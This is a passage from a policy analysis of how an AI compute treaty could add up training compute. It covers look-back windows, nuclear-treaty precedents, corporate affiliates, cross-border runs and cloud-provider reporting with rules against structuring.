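| | Software 60 | 2.1 months |
| | Spending left out | 8.5 months |
| Restricted development (24 months) | Hardware 1.12 | 22 months |
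| | Spending left out | 26 months |
| | Software 3 | 10 months |
| | Software 1.2 | 44 months |
| | No software progress | 137 months |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49, above the 1.37 that Rahman used. The higher figure shortens the run by only a few days.

Estimates of software progress vary much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, uses benchmark scores to argue for a far higher figure, though a commenter considered it an overestimate. On current trends, all these figures imply runs shorter than six months, so the disagreement matters little for a twelve-month window.

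Spending is a more serious complication because, as Epoch AI argues, developers can add newly bought chips during a run and so have much less reason to wait for a larger budget. Leaving spending out, Epoch AI estimates the longest worthwhile run at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a fuller calculation that allows new chips to join a run but keeps the training method fixed from the start. With Rahman's inputs, their equation gives about 6.3 months on current trends and about 25 months (765 days) under restrictions.

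In the restricted world, software accounts for more than four-fifths of the sum, and the result depends heavily on how well the treaty restrains research. If the restrictions fail and software keeps improving threefold a year, the longest run is ten months. If they work better than Rahman assumes and software improves only 1.2-fold a year, the longest run is almost four years.

There is some evidence for the slower rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates that at 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount of compute, efficiency may have improved only twentyfold in ten years, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a breakdown in which only a 2.6-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 was independent of scale. If software progressed only that fast under a treaty, the longest run would last between five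 and six years. But this rate is probably too slow for a model near 10^25 FLOP, which is large enough to benefit from many techniques that work best at scale.

The formula also describes a developer racing to have the best model by a certain date. A developer that only wants to pass the threshold is not racing and can take longer. Rahman points out that a longer run gives whistleblowers and inspectors more time to expose it, but is also harder to detect because it needs fewer chips and sites. Sevilla and colleagues expect real runs to be shorter than their formula suggests, because progress is unpredictable and developers who rent chips do better to wait and then train briefly on many chips.

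A three-year window is sensible for a strict treaty. It exceeds the 740 days by almost half and covers most of the cases in the table. The chemical treaty also covers the previous three years for some substances, though it doesn't add the years together. On current trends, 15 months would be enough. In either case, developers should keep their logs for longer than the window, say ten years, because the treaty's members could lengthen it later and would then need the older records.

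A longer window also counts more lawful work toward the threshold. A firm that uses 4×10^24 FLOP a year on small models stays below 10^25 over twelve months but reaches 1.2×10^25 over three years. This is acceptable if the firm only has to account for its models, but a ban on that basis would be harsh.

### What the nuclear test treaties add together

Two treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union have rules for adding up the yields of explosions that are close together in time and distance. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limits underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. Under its 1990 protocol, two or more explosions at a test site count as one test, with their yields added together, if they occur within a total of 0.1 second and inside a circle two kilometres across.

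The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), which entered into force in 1990, covers explosions outside the weapon test sites. It defines a "group explosion" as a set of explosions in which each follows the previous one within five seconds and all the locations can be connected by straight lines of no more than 40 kilometres each. Three explosions at zero, four and eight seconds that meet the distance limit therefore form one group, even though the last comes eight seconds after the first.

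No single explosion may exceed 150 kilotons. A group of explosions may exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other side can identify each explosion and determine its yield, and no group may exceed 1,500 kilotons. Two 100-kiloton explosions set off four seconds apart count as a group, so they are lawful only with these measurements. If they are set off six seconds apart, they count as separate explosions and their yields are not added together.

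Such short intervals make sense for explosions because the first does not increase the yield of the second. They would be useless for AI training, in which every session builds on the last. A developer could also easily evade a rule that linked sessions by the length of the pause between them, by waiting a day longer than the rule allows.

The rule on groups of explosions totaling more than 150 kilotons is more useful. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions For Peaceful Purposes* explains that the verification measures were meant to prevent a country from gaining weapon-related benefits that the test ban prohibited. A country using such a group must make each explosion measurable. A compute treaty could likewise count all training within the window together unless the developer shows that the parts went into different models.

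### When the duty begins

A duty to notify can begin when a developer plans to exceed the threshold, when it does so, or when it finishes the model. The 3×10^25 FLOP run on 10,000 H100s passes the 10^25 threshold on the twelfth day and ends on the 35th. A notice on completion arrives more than three weeks later, when the model already exists. The developer can also delay the notice by calling the model unfinished while using it internally.

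The wording of a threshold can leave unclear when it applies. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the revoked US executive order as covering any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Taken alone, that phrase fits a completed run better than a planned one.

Crossing the threshold is easier to establish, because it depends on a count, not on anyone's intentions. But if the treaty bans training above the threshold, a notice at that point comes after the violation. A warning at half the threshold gives little time to respond when the cluster is large. Starting from 5×10^24 FLOP, 10,000 H100s reach 10^25 in about six days, and 100,000 reach it in 14 hours.

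The duty to give notice should therefore begin when a training run is planned, as it does for explosions under the treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. Under that treaty, a country must give notice at least 180 days before it starts placing the explosives if the planned yield exceeds 35 kilotons, which is less than a quarter of the limit for a single explosion. The notice states the date, the place, the purpose and the planned yield of each device.

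A developer might claim that it never planned to cross the threshold. To avoid arguments about intent, the treaty could base the duty to give notice on how much compute the assigned chips can supply. For example, notice could be due once the model's total training compute so far, plus 30 days of training at full speed on those chips, would exceed 10^25 FLOP.

| Chips assigned | Possible in 30 days | Notice due when the model's total reaches |
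|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 2.6×10^25 FLOP | Zero, before training starts |
| 1,000 H100s | 2.6×10^24 FLOP | 7.4×10^24 FLOP |
| 16 H100s | 4×10^22 FLOP | 9.96×10^24 FLOP |

This rule would also apply to a developer that wants to use 10,000 chips for a small run of 4×10^24 FLOP. The developer could file a short declaration with a stopping point, and continuing past that point without a new notice would be a violation. The treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions treats changed plans similarly. Once the other side has decided to verify an explosion, a change that requires more extensive verification generally means another wait of at least 90 days.

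If the threshold triggers safety duties, they should apply in full as soon as total training compute crosses it. When the model is complete, the developer should replace its estimates with measured totals.

### Paused runs and changing thresholds

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP, pauses for 37 months and then adds another 8×10^24. The rolling three-year total never exceeds 8×10^24, but the model's own total reaches 1.6×10^25. The treaty should require the developer to keep a paused run open in its records for as long as anyone holds the weights. To resume the run, the developer would then have to file an updated notice that carries over the old total, even if it has renamed the model.

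Thresholds can change during a run too. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, and Scher and colleagues would allow changes to theirs after their agreement takes effect. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To match that, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to 3.3×10^24 after one year. If the compute needed fell only 1.5-fold each year, as Rahman assumes, the threshold would still have to drop to about 4.4×10^24 by the end of a 740-day run.

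A treaty should apply to each day's training the threshold in force on that day, while still counting all earlier compute towards the model's total. If the threshold on the starting date applied throughout, developers would have a reason to start many runs before a reduction and keep them open for years. Applying the new threshold retroactively would be unfair, because it would make illegal what was lawful at the time.

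Suppose a model has reached 5×10^24 FLOP when the threshold drops from 10^25 to 3.3×10^24. The developer has done nothing wrong and may keep the model, but any further training needs permission. The treaty could let developers finish runs they had declared before the change was announced, provided they finish within perhaps 60 days and stay under the old threshold. If the members raise the threshold instead, the developer can continue training up to the new one, but earlier violations of the old threshold still count.

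## Adding compute across affiliated firms and partners

A model's total includes all the training in its lineage, whichever company did it. Someone has to declare that total using records that belong to the companies that ran the chips. A treaty therefore needs rules on which legal persons (companies and other bodies that can sign contracts in their own name) to group together, who is responsible for the total, and what an inspector may assume about two related firms before seeing their training logs.

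### Ownership, control and common projects

Suppose a parent company owns 60 per cent of firm A. It owns 45 per cent of firm B, but appoints B's management under an agreement with the other shareholders. It has no stake in firm C, an independent company, but the two have signed a joint training agreement. A, B and C each use 4×10^24 FLOP to train the same model, and the parent has no chips of its own.

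| Test | What the inspector asks | Firms included | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership | Does the parent own at least half of the firm? | A | 4×10^24 FLOP |
| Control in fact | Can the parent decide what the firm does? | A and B | 8×10^24 FLOP |
| Common project | Did the firm contribute to the same model? | A, B and C | 1.2×10^25 FLOP |

The total passes 10^25 only under the common-project test.

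Ownership is the easiest of these to check where companies must register their shareholders, but it is also easy to change. If the parent sells 11 per cent of A to a friendly investor, its stake falls to 49 per cent and the total under the ownership test drops to zero, even though the training run continues as before.

A test of control in fact would still include A after the sale if the parent kept the power to direct it. Inspectors would look for voting agreements, board appointments, vetoes over the budget, and loans that the lender can recall at any time. Many of these arrangements are private. Control can also be partial. For example, an investor may be able to block a merger but have no say in what the firm trains.

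Firms under common ownership or control may train unrelated models, so corporate ties, like fast links between sites, are better used as a reason to investigate. The firms would have to show which model each portion of their compute was used to train. If they couldn't, the inspector would add the portions together.

The common-project test should then determine the sum. A firm takes part in a project if it trains weights in the model's lineage or generates training data for the model, even if it has no written contract and doesn't know about the other participants. If C believed that the parent's own firms had used only 2×10^24 FLOP, the model's total would still be 1.2×10^25 FLOP. C's compute should count regardless of what C knew, though its knowledge should affect whether it pays a penalty.

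### Where existing rules draw the line

California's SB 53 uses a control test to add up revenue, but not compute. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A developer of a model above 10^26 operations counts as a large developer, with extra duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that developed such a model and had $100 million in revenue would therefore be a large developer if its parent earned another $450 million that year.

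The law doesn't apply the phrase "together with its affiliates" to compute. If two affiliates each perform 6×10^25 operations of one run, the total of 1.2×10^26 is above California's threshold, but the affiliate clause doesn't authorize anyone to add the halves. The state would have to argue that one of the firms was the developer of the whole model. Adding the phrase to the compute threshold would solve this for A and B, but not for C.

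The United States chose a test based only on ownership for its export controls. Its Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Until September 2025, a listing covered a company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could evade the restrictions by creating new foreign firms, and that it had to keep publishing new rules to name those firms.

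The BIS Affiliates Rule automatically extended the restrictions on listed parties to any foreign firm in which they hold at least 50 per cent. Their stakes are added together, so two listed parties holding 30 and 20 per cent are enough, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. Stakes held through other covered firms count too. If a listed company owns half of one firm and that firm owns half of another, the rule covers both, although the listed company's economic share in the second is only 25 per cent.

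Under a treaty with the same test, the parent's 45 per cent of B would not be enough to include B. If A bought another 5 per cent of B, B would be included, because A's stake would count in full. The parent's power to appoint B's managers would not make B an affiliate. In the export rule, such ties are only a "red flag" that requires the exporter to investigate further. The bureau can still list a firm like B by name, and it asked for comments on whether the 50 per cent threshold should be lower.

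The rule's treatment of missing information is worth copying. An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out the size of the stake, obtain a licence or find an exception that applies. The bureau acknowledges that this takes more work than checking names against a list, especially when the owners are private companies.

The rule applied for only six weeks, so there is little experience of how well it works. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it that November. A year later the bureau extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, to match an extension of the trade truce between the United States and China. The rule will return on that date unless the bureau acts again. National Law Review expects it to remain a bargaining chip. A treaty should not let a single member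 suspend its aggregation rule.

The proposal by Casper and colleagues comes closer to a common-project test. They define a developer so that several legal entities in a formal partnership count as one. This would include C through its training agreement and give the full 1.2×10^25 FLOP. But because the partnership must be formal, the definition stops firms from dividing the work by passing a model around through published checkpoints only if they have a contract to do so. They leave crowdsourced projects to more detailed standards.

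An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 goes further in one respect. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the limit equals about 758 H100s. At the pace assumed earlier, that many chips would take five months to perform 10^25 FLOP.

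The limit applies to computing power that the data centre provides "to or for" a restricted company. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this includes power rented by an outside customer that is "participating in the training" of models for such a company. A firm in C's position could therefore fall under the rule without any ownership tie. The data centre's checks on its customers must also cover direct and indirect control. The bureau says this will stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

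The American rule continues to apply after the chips arrive. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs authorisation for the change if it later begins to provide restricted access. A compute treaty could likewise require a new declaration whenever a developer's owners or partners change during a run. But the American rule measures the capacity available to a company, not the operations used on one model, and it is too new to have an enforcement record.

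### Evidence from the chip trade

The clearest official evidence that companies use corporate boundaries to get around export controls is the bureau's explanation of the Affiliates Rule. The best-known recent case involving AI chips, that of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, is still under investigation. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, along with six companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand that an official said had links to it, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

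Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Megaspeed began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company. The US government has been investigating Megaspeed's ownership structure and whether it smuggled Nvidia chips into China. The other blacklisted companies include Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and a Singapore unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

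The Commerce Department based the listings on a "significant risk" of diversion, not on a finding that diversion took place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent alleged that there were "obviously pass-through shell companies". Megaspeed says it complies with the law, and Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips.

The department opened its investigation in 2024 and visited Megaspeed in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The listing came 17 months after the visit. That delay matters for a treaty whatever the investigators conclude, because a large training run can finish in little more than a month. If each affiliate had to be named before its compute was added, the compute would usually be added too late.

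### Who should declare

Each model should have one lead developer, the person or body that directs the training and decides who receives the weights. The lead developer declares the model's total training compute, while the other participants supply records and are responsible for their accuracy. In the example, the parent declares all 1.2×10^25 FLOP, although it owns no chips. If the parent and C direct the run together, their agreement should name one of them as lead. If it doesn't, both should have to declare the full total.

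A minority investor that also supplies cloud capacity should not count as a developer merely because it rents out chips. Suppose a cloud company owns 30 per cent of a laboratory, which uses the company's chips to train a model with 9×10^24 FLOP. The cloud company uses 5×10^24 FLOP to train an unrelated model of its own. The two amounts should not be added together. The laboratory declares its model, and the cloud company confirms how much chip time it supplied.

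The answer changes if the investor copies the laboratory's weights and uses its own 5×10^24 FLOP to train them further. The resulting model has a total of 1.4×10^25 FLOP, and the investor has to declare it. An investor may also have more control than its shares give it. An investor that is the laboratory's only source of chips can stop a run by withdrawing them, so an inspector should be able to ask both firms to account for their training compute.

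If two companies each own half of a joint venture, an ownership test of "more than 50 per cent" assigns the venture to neither of them. "50 per cent or more" is safer because it assigns the venture to both. The venture should declare its own models, and both owners should be liable for the declaration because they could dissolve the venture once the training is finished.

Each owner of a joint venture should count all of the venture's training compute, even if the owners split its profits. Suppose the venture trains a model with 6×10^24 FLOP, and one owner takes the weights and trains them with another 5×10^24 FLOP. If that owner counted only half of the venture's compute, its total would be 8×10^24 FLOP. The correct total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP, because the weights are the product of all the earlier training.

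A client's declaration includes the work its contractors do. Casper and colleagues would likewise count services a developer buys and work it outsources. If a client trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and pays a contractor to apply another 2.5×10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the client declares 1.05×10^25 FLOP. The contractor provides a signed statement of the operations that it and any subcontractors performed. A contractor with twenty clients does not add their projects together unless several clients pay for parts of the same model.

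For an open volunteer project such as Covenant-72B, whoever runs the program that accepts or rejects updates should make the declaration. If 70 volunteers shared a run of 10^25 FLOP equally, each would contribute about 1.4×10^23 FLOP, which is below the de minimis cap of 5×10^23. They would have nothing to file, but all their accepted work would still count towards the model's total. If a project has no identifiable organiser, nobody can declare it in advance. The treaty could then require its members to forbid people in their territory from contributing until someone takes responsibility for the project.

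A firm may also transfer a partly trained model to an unrelated firm. The second firm has to count the earlier training, as it would for a public model, and should declare the combined total before it starts. Even if the first firm stayed below the threshold, it should have to report the transfer and pass on its compute record with the weights. It would share the liability only if it knew the second firm intended to train past the threshold without permission. If the record is missing, perhaps because the first firm is bankrupt, an inspector can estimate the earlier training as the most compute the first firm's chips could have performed in the time available.

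### Regulating the developer as a whole

Some of these difficulties arise because the treaty counts compute model by model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that AI law should apply to large developers as a whole. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and say a law could instead count only spending on compute.

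They argue in part that training compute has become a poorer guide to a model's abilities because models now also gain from extra compute during use. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

With a company-wide rule, no one has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The developer can report at regular intervals on everything it is training or using. The rule can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee. It doesn't apply to small companies, and regulators can concentrate on the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan place at the frontier.

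They also describe a case that a lineage count misses. A developer might use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then train a new model with that design using much less compute. Because the older model contributed neither weights nor training data, its compute does not count towards the new one, however important the discovery was. A law that covers the entire developer would still cover the new model.

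But spending can be split too. If A, B and C each spend $400 million on their joint model, the total is $400 million under the ownership test, $800 million under the control test and $1.2 billion under the common-project test. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators can already disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners or affiliates. In some cases, courts can make owners pay a company's debts or treat related companies as one in bankruptcy. Labour and banking law have their own tests for companies run as one business. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that attempts at evasion would be obvious because so few firms can train frontier models.

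That is a good answer for A and B, but it is less convincing for C because these doctrines mainly concern companies with common owners or management. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention "related entities acting in concert", but a law would have to define that phrase broadly to include an independent partner.

A billion-dollar threshold would also miss most of what a treaty limit of 10^25 FLOP is meant to catch. At the pace assumed earlier, a run of that size needs about 2.8 million H100-hours, which would cost less than $6 million at $2 an hour. The proposal was designed for frontier companies and acknowledges that it may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier.

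A treaty that prohibits training above a set amount of compute therefore still has to count by model. It can add a duty for the whole developer, such as requiring any corporate group with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents to list all its training runs and partners each year. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a mixed rule, in which training one model above a compute threshold brings all of the developer's risky activities under regulation. This would make it harder to move work to a sister project after the first declaration, but that declaration would still depend on adding up the compute correctly.

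### When the parts lie in different states

Now suppose that A, B and C are in three different states. Each national authority sees a firm that used 4×10^24 FLOP and can truthfully report that no firm in its territory exceeded 10^25. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that separate state laws may also define training compute differently, so that one state's law covers a model and another's does not. The treaty itself should therefore contain the counting rules, and each run should keep the same identifying number across borders.

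One state should be responsible for the whole model. The obvious choice is the state where the lead developer has its headquarters, with the other states obliged to send it their records. If the lead developer is a subsidiary, the treaty can use its ultimate parent instead, as the American rule of November 2026 does. Because the parent could move its headquarters or sell the subsidiary during the run, the original state should remain responsible until another state formally takes over.

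A treaty should not exempt a member's own firms. The American rules are export controls, so they partly exempt US firms. The Affiliates Rule excludes US companies even if a listed party owns half of them, and the rule on remote access does not cover data centres inside the United States. If every treaty member made similar exceptions, part of a cross-border run could be left out of every member's total.

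Participants outside the treaty are a more serious problem. If C is in a non-member state, that state's government has no duty to inspect C or share its records. C's 4×10^24 FLOP should still count, and the parent should have to obtain C's records before A and B use its work. But an inspector may be unable to verify those records, and no wording of the rule can give the treaty body access to C's data centre.

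National totals can help find missing compute, as they do for chemicals, but mostly in countries with few AI chips. A state with 500 H100s running all year at the assumed pace performs about 1.6×10^25 FLOP, so an unexplained 4×10^24 is a quarter of its total. In a state with 50,000 H100s, the same amount is about 0.25 per cent of the total and would be easy to overlook.

Chip imports and electricity use give an independent check on these totals. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose both, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a state imports 2,000 chips and its data centres declare 1,200, inspectors need to account for the other 800. Electricity use can show whether a site reported as idle is running, but not what computation it is doing.

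A low national total can also rule out a large run within one country. A state with 300 H100s would perform about 9×10^24 FLOP in a year, too little to train a model past 10^25 on its own in that time. Its chips could still supply part of a foreign run. If B were majority-owned or the reporting rule were based on control, reporting by ultimate parent as well as by state would help by showing A and B together, with 8×10^24 FLOP. C's share would still be listed under another company.

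## Adding compute across cloud customers and providers

If a developer divides the run of 3×10^25 FLOP equally among four unrelated cloud providers, each provider can truthfully say that its customer stayed below 10^25 FLOP. To find the total, someone has to work out that all four customers are the same developer and then add up the chip time.

### What a provider knows about its customers

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues read cloud providers' privacy policies and interviewed six of the companies to find out which data a regulator could use.

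| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses, devices | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, at a cost in performance |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, at a cost in performance |
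| Code, training data, model settings | No | Does not apply |

The billing records are the most useful. If a customer rented 1,000 H100s for 30 days, no single job can have used more than about 2.6×10^24 FLOP at the pace assumed earlier. But the bill is the same whether the customer trained one model, trained twenty small ones or spent the month answering users' questions. Providers also can't tell whether two jobs trained the same weights, because they don't normally look at code or data. Traffic records may at least point to a partner site.

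A cloud provider can fairly easily connect several accounts held by one customer by comparing payment details, devices and traffic. If four accounts that have each used 3×10^24 FLOP turn out to belong to one customer, the provider can add them up to 1.2×10^25 FLOP from its own records. A treaty should require providers to do this and to include chip time sold through resellers. It should also treat a company's own AI team as a customer of the company's data centres. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider has a strong incentive to help a developer under-report if the provider is itself the developer or has a large stake in it.

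When a developer uses several providers, nobody has all the records. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that customer checks and monitoring were developing too slowly to solve this problem. Heim and colleagues were less worried, because they were considering a threshold just above the compute used to train the largest existing models. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much compute, so a developer would have to find more than ten large providers to stay below the threshold at each. That reasoning doesn't apply to a treaty threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which about 320 H100s can reach in a year. A developer could split the run of 3×10^25 FLOP across four medium-sized providers and stay below the threshold at each.

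### Laws on identifying customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department (2024) proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the Secretary of Commerce would set the technical definition of a large model later.

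The Commerce Department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* seems to have stalled. AGORA still listed it as unfinished in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked the order behind the rule's requirement to report AI training. The rule's identity checks also rested on an older order, but they didn't become law either. In June 2026, cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS.

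The proposal would have been a poor basis for adding up compute because it covered only foreign customers and would have missed an American developer with accounts at four providers. Heim and colleagues would include domestic customers but check only those who rent enough chips to train a frontier model. Because there are few such customers, providers could investigate each one thoroughly, including who ultimately owns it.

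Other American measures use export controls. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that, under a 2025 policy, exporters may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider if they know the chips will train AI for companies based in China. The remote-access rule of November 2026 adds customer checks at foreign data centres but not at those in the United States. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would cover both by treating remote access to chips as an export. According to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), the House of Representatives had passed the bill by May 2026, after an earlier version failed in the Senate.

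These measures are meant to keep certain customers from using American chips, not to add up the compute that one customer rents from several providers. Adding it up still requires customer checks, because providers can't match names that nobody has verified.

### How low the reporting level has to be

Suppose there are N providers, and each must report any customer whose total use within the look-back window exceeds r. If a customer has k identities at each provider that nobody has connected, it can use r under every one of them without being reported. The most it can use unreported is

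N × k × r

To be certain of at least one report before a customer passes the threshold T, the treaty needs

r ≤ T / (N × k)

If the treaty threshold T is 10^25 FLOP and a customer uses one identity at each of 20 providers, the reporting threshold r at each provider can be no higher than 5×10^23 FLOP. That is about what 16 H100s would perform in a year at peak throughput.

| Providers (N) | Identities at each (k) | Highest safe r | H100s running for a year |
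|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10^25 FLOP | 320 |
| 10 | 1 | 10^24 FLOP | 32 |
| 20 | 1 | 5×10^23 FLOP | 16 |
| 20 | 5 | 10^23 FLOP | 3 |
| 200 | 5 | 10^22 FLOP | 0.3 |

The formula depends on two numbers that are hard to know. N must count every provider whose chips could contribute a useful share, not only the handful that could host a frontier run. Suppose 200 small firms each rent out eight H100s. None can supply more than 2.5×10^23 FLOP in a year, so at a reporting level of 5×10^23 FLOP, none would have to file a report in the first year. Together they could supply 5×10^25 FLOP in that year, five times the threshold of 10^25. Coordinating 200 sites would be slow and conspicuous, but 40 would be enough to reach the threshold. The rules therefore need to set a lower reporting level for small providers or require them to list all their AI customers each year.

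The number of identities, k, depends on how good the checks are. The treaty body could estimate it by hiring testers to open several accounts under different names. If testers regularly opened five accounts at one provider, drafters would have to lower r to a fifth or improve the checks. Improving the checks is better, because a lower r also affects every honest customer.

A report also omits the customer's compute at other providers. A customer could use 4.9×10^23 FLOP at each of 19 providers and 10^24 at a twentieth, for a total of 1.03×10^25. Only the twentieth provider would file a report, and it would show a tenth of the threshold. Each report should therefore trigger a query to all the other providers for that customer's complete records. Without such queries, r would have to be much lower. For example, keeping the unreported part below 5 per cent of the threshold would require an r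 of 2.5×10^22 FLOP, which a single server with eight H100s performs in about five weeks.

### How many ordinary customers this would catch

At $2 per chip-hour, 5×10^23 FLOP costs about $280,000. Universities, drug companies and firms that run a busy chatbot can all spend that much in a year. If compute is added up over a three-year window, even a customer that rents one eight-chip server continuously will pass 5×10^23 FLOP after two years.

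The number of such customers isn't public, but the number of chips sets an upper limit. If providers rent out 100,000 H100s for a year, at most 6,250 customers can have 16 each. The real number will be lower, since large customers rent far more. For example, the Chinese company Tencent agreed to rent 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips from a Japanese provider, according to Tan. At most about 310 customers could use 10^25 FLOP each on those 100,000 H100s, and only they would have to account for their models.

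Providers already have the figures, so a few thousand reports a year would be manageable if billing systems produced them automatically. Investigating the reports is the expensive part, so each should contain only a few items, such as the verified customer, the chip type, the hours and the dates. Identity checks have to begin well below the reporting level, because otherwise a customer could stay under it by opening more unverified accounts. A reasonable starting point is 10^22 FLOP, or about $5,600 of chip time. A customer who kept every account below that level would need at least 1,000 accounts to reach 10^25 FLOP.

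Tan would likewise apply strict checks once a renter exceeds a certain amount of compute, but his own example shows how easily people misjudge what that amount should be. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which he considers orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model. If they were B200s, however, at the pace assumed earlier they would pass a reporting level of 5×10^23 FLOP in little more than a day and could reach 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks.

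### What banks add together, and the crime of structuring

American banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the government. It must also treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank totals deposits and withdrawals separately, and counts all its US branches together. Three deposits of $4,000 at three branches on the same day therefore require a report of $12,000. The same deposits at three different banks do not require a report, nor do deposits of $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday.

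A separate law makes it a crime, called structuring, to break up transactions to avoid these reports. It covers transactions of any size, across several banks and several days, even if the money is legal. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1994, a gambler named Waldemar Ratzlaf wanted to pay a casino debt with $100,000 in cash. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. The court overturned his conviction because the law then required proof that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the purpose was to avoid a report.

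For compute, the aggregation rule would require a provider to add up all the chip time it supplies to or for one customer, under every account and at every data centre. The words "to or for" cover chip time that a front company rents on someone else's behalf. The rule should apply to connections the provider could discover from its own records, as well as those it knows about. Otherwise a provider could avoid reporting by not checking them. The provider would add up chip time over the look-back window, instead of the one-day period that banks use.

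The structuring offence would forbid splitting compute use among any number of accounts or providers to avoid a report or a threshold. A treaty binds states, so each member would have to put the offence into its own criminal law. The following table shows how the two rules work with a reporting level of 5×10^23 FLOP.

| A customer uses 2×10^23 FLOP in each of | Reason | Provider's report | Structuring |
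|---|---|---|---|
| Three accounts at one provider | Separate budgets for three departments | Yes, 6×10^23 | No |
| Three providers | None had enough free chips | No | No |
| Three providers | To avoid a report | No | Yes |

A treaty needs both an aggregation rule and an offence of deliberately splitting a run to avoid the limit. Providers can apply the aggregation rule automatically during a run because it requires no proof of intent, but it misses customers who spread their use thinly enough. The offence covers those customers and anyone who helps them, but prosecutors usually learn the purpose only afterwards, from messages or a witness, when the model may already exist. A customer who stays just under the limit at every provider gives grounds for suspicion, though many customers use several providers for price or reliability. The penalty should also depend on the amount of compute hidden,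 since hiding 6×10^23 FLOP breaks a reporting rule, while hiding 3×10^25 evades the treaty threshold itself.

### A central register

The simplest way to combine the records is for every provider to report to a central register, which adds up each customer's compute. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes such a system for a threshold of 10^26 operations. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run and that these providers verify their customers. Providers would classify a job as possible training if its total compute, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines exceeded a limit.

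A program would then examine each customer's possible training jobs over every period. It would add up jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged a lot of data. If the total or the average speed was too high, an inspector would investigate. The speed limit gives an early warning. A developer needs an average of about 107 H100s to reach 10^25 FLOP within three years, so the register could flag a customer who rents more than that in the first week.

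Seferis and Fist set the limit for a single job at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold, because several jobs may belong to one run. Applying the reporting level to everything a customer rents is safer, since the customer decides how to divide its work into jobs. Seferis and Fist also rely on parallel jobs exchanging enough data to stand out, and acknowledge that their method would fail if the exchanges became very small. Low-communication training has made them considerably smaller. A register can avoid this weakness if all of a customer's chip time is added up before anyone asks about the models.

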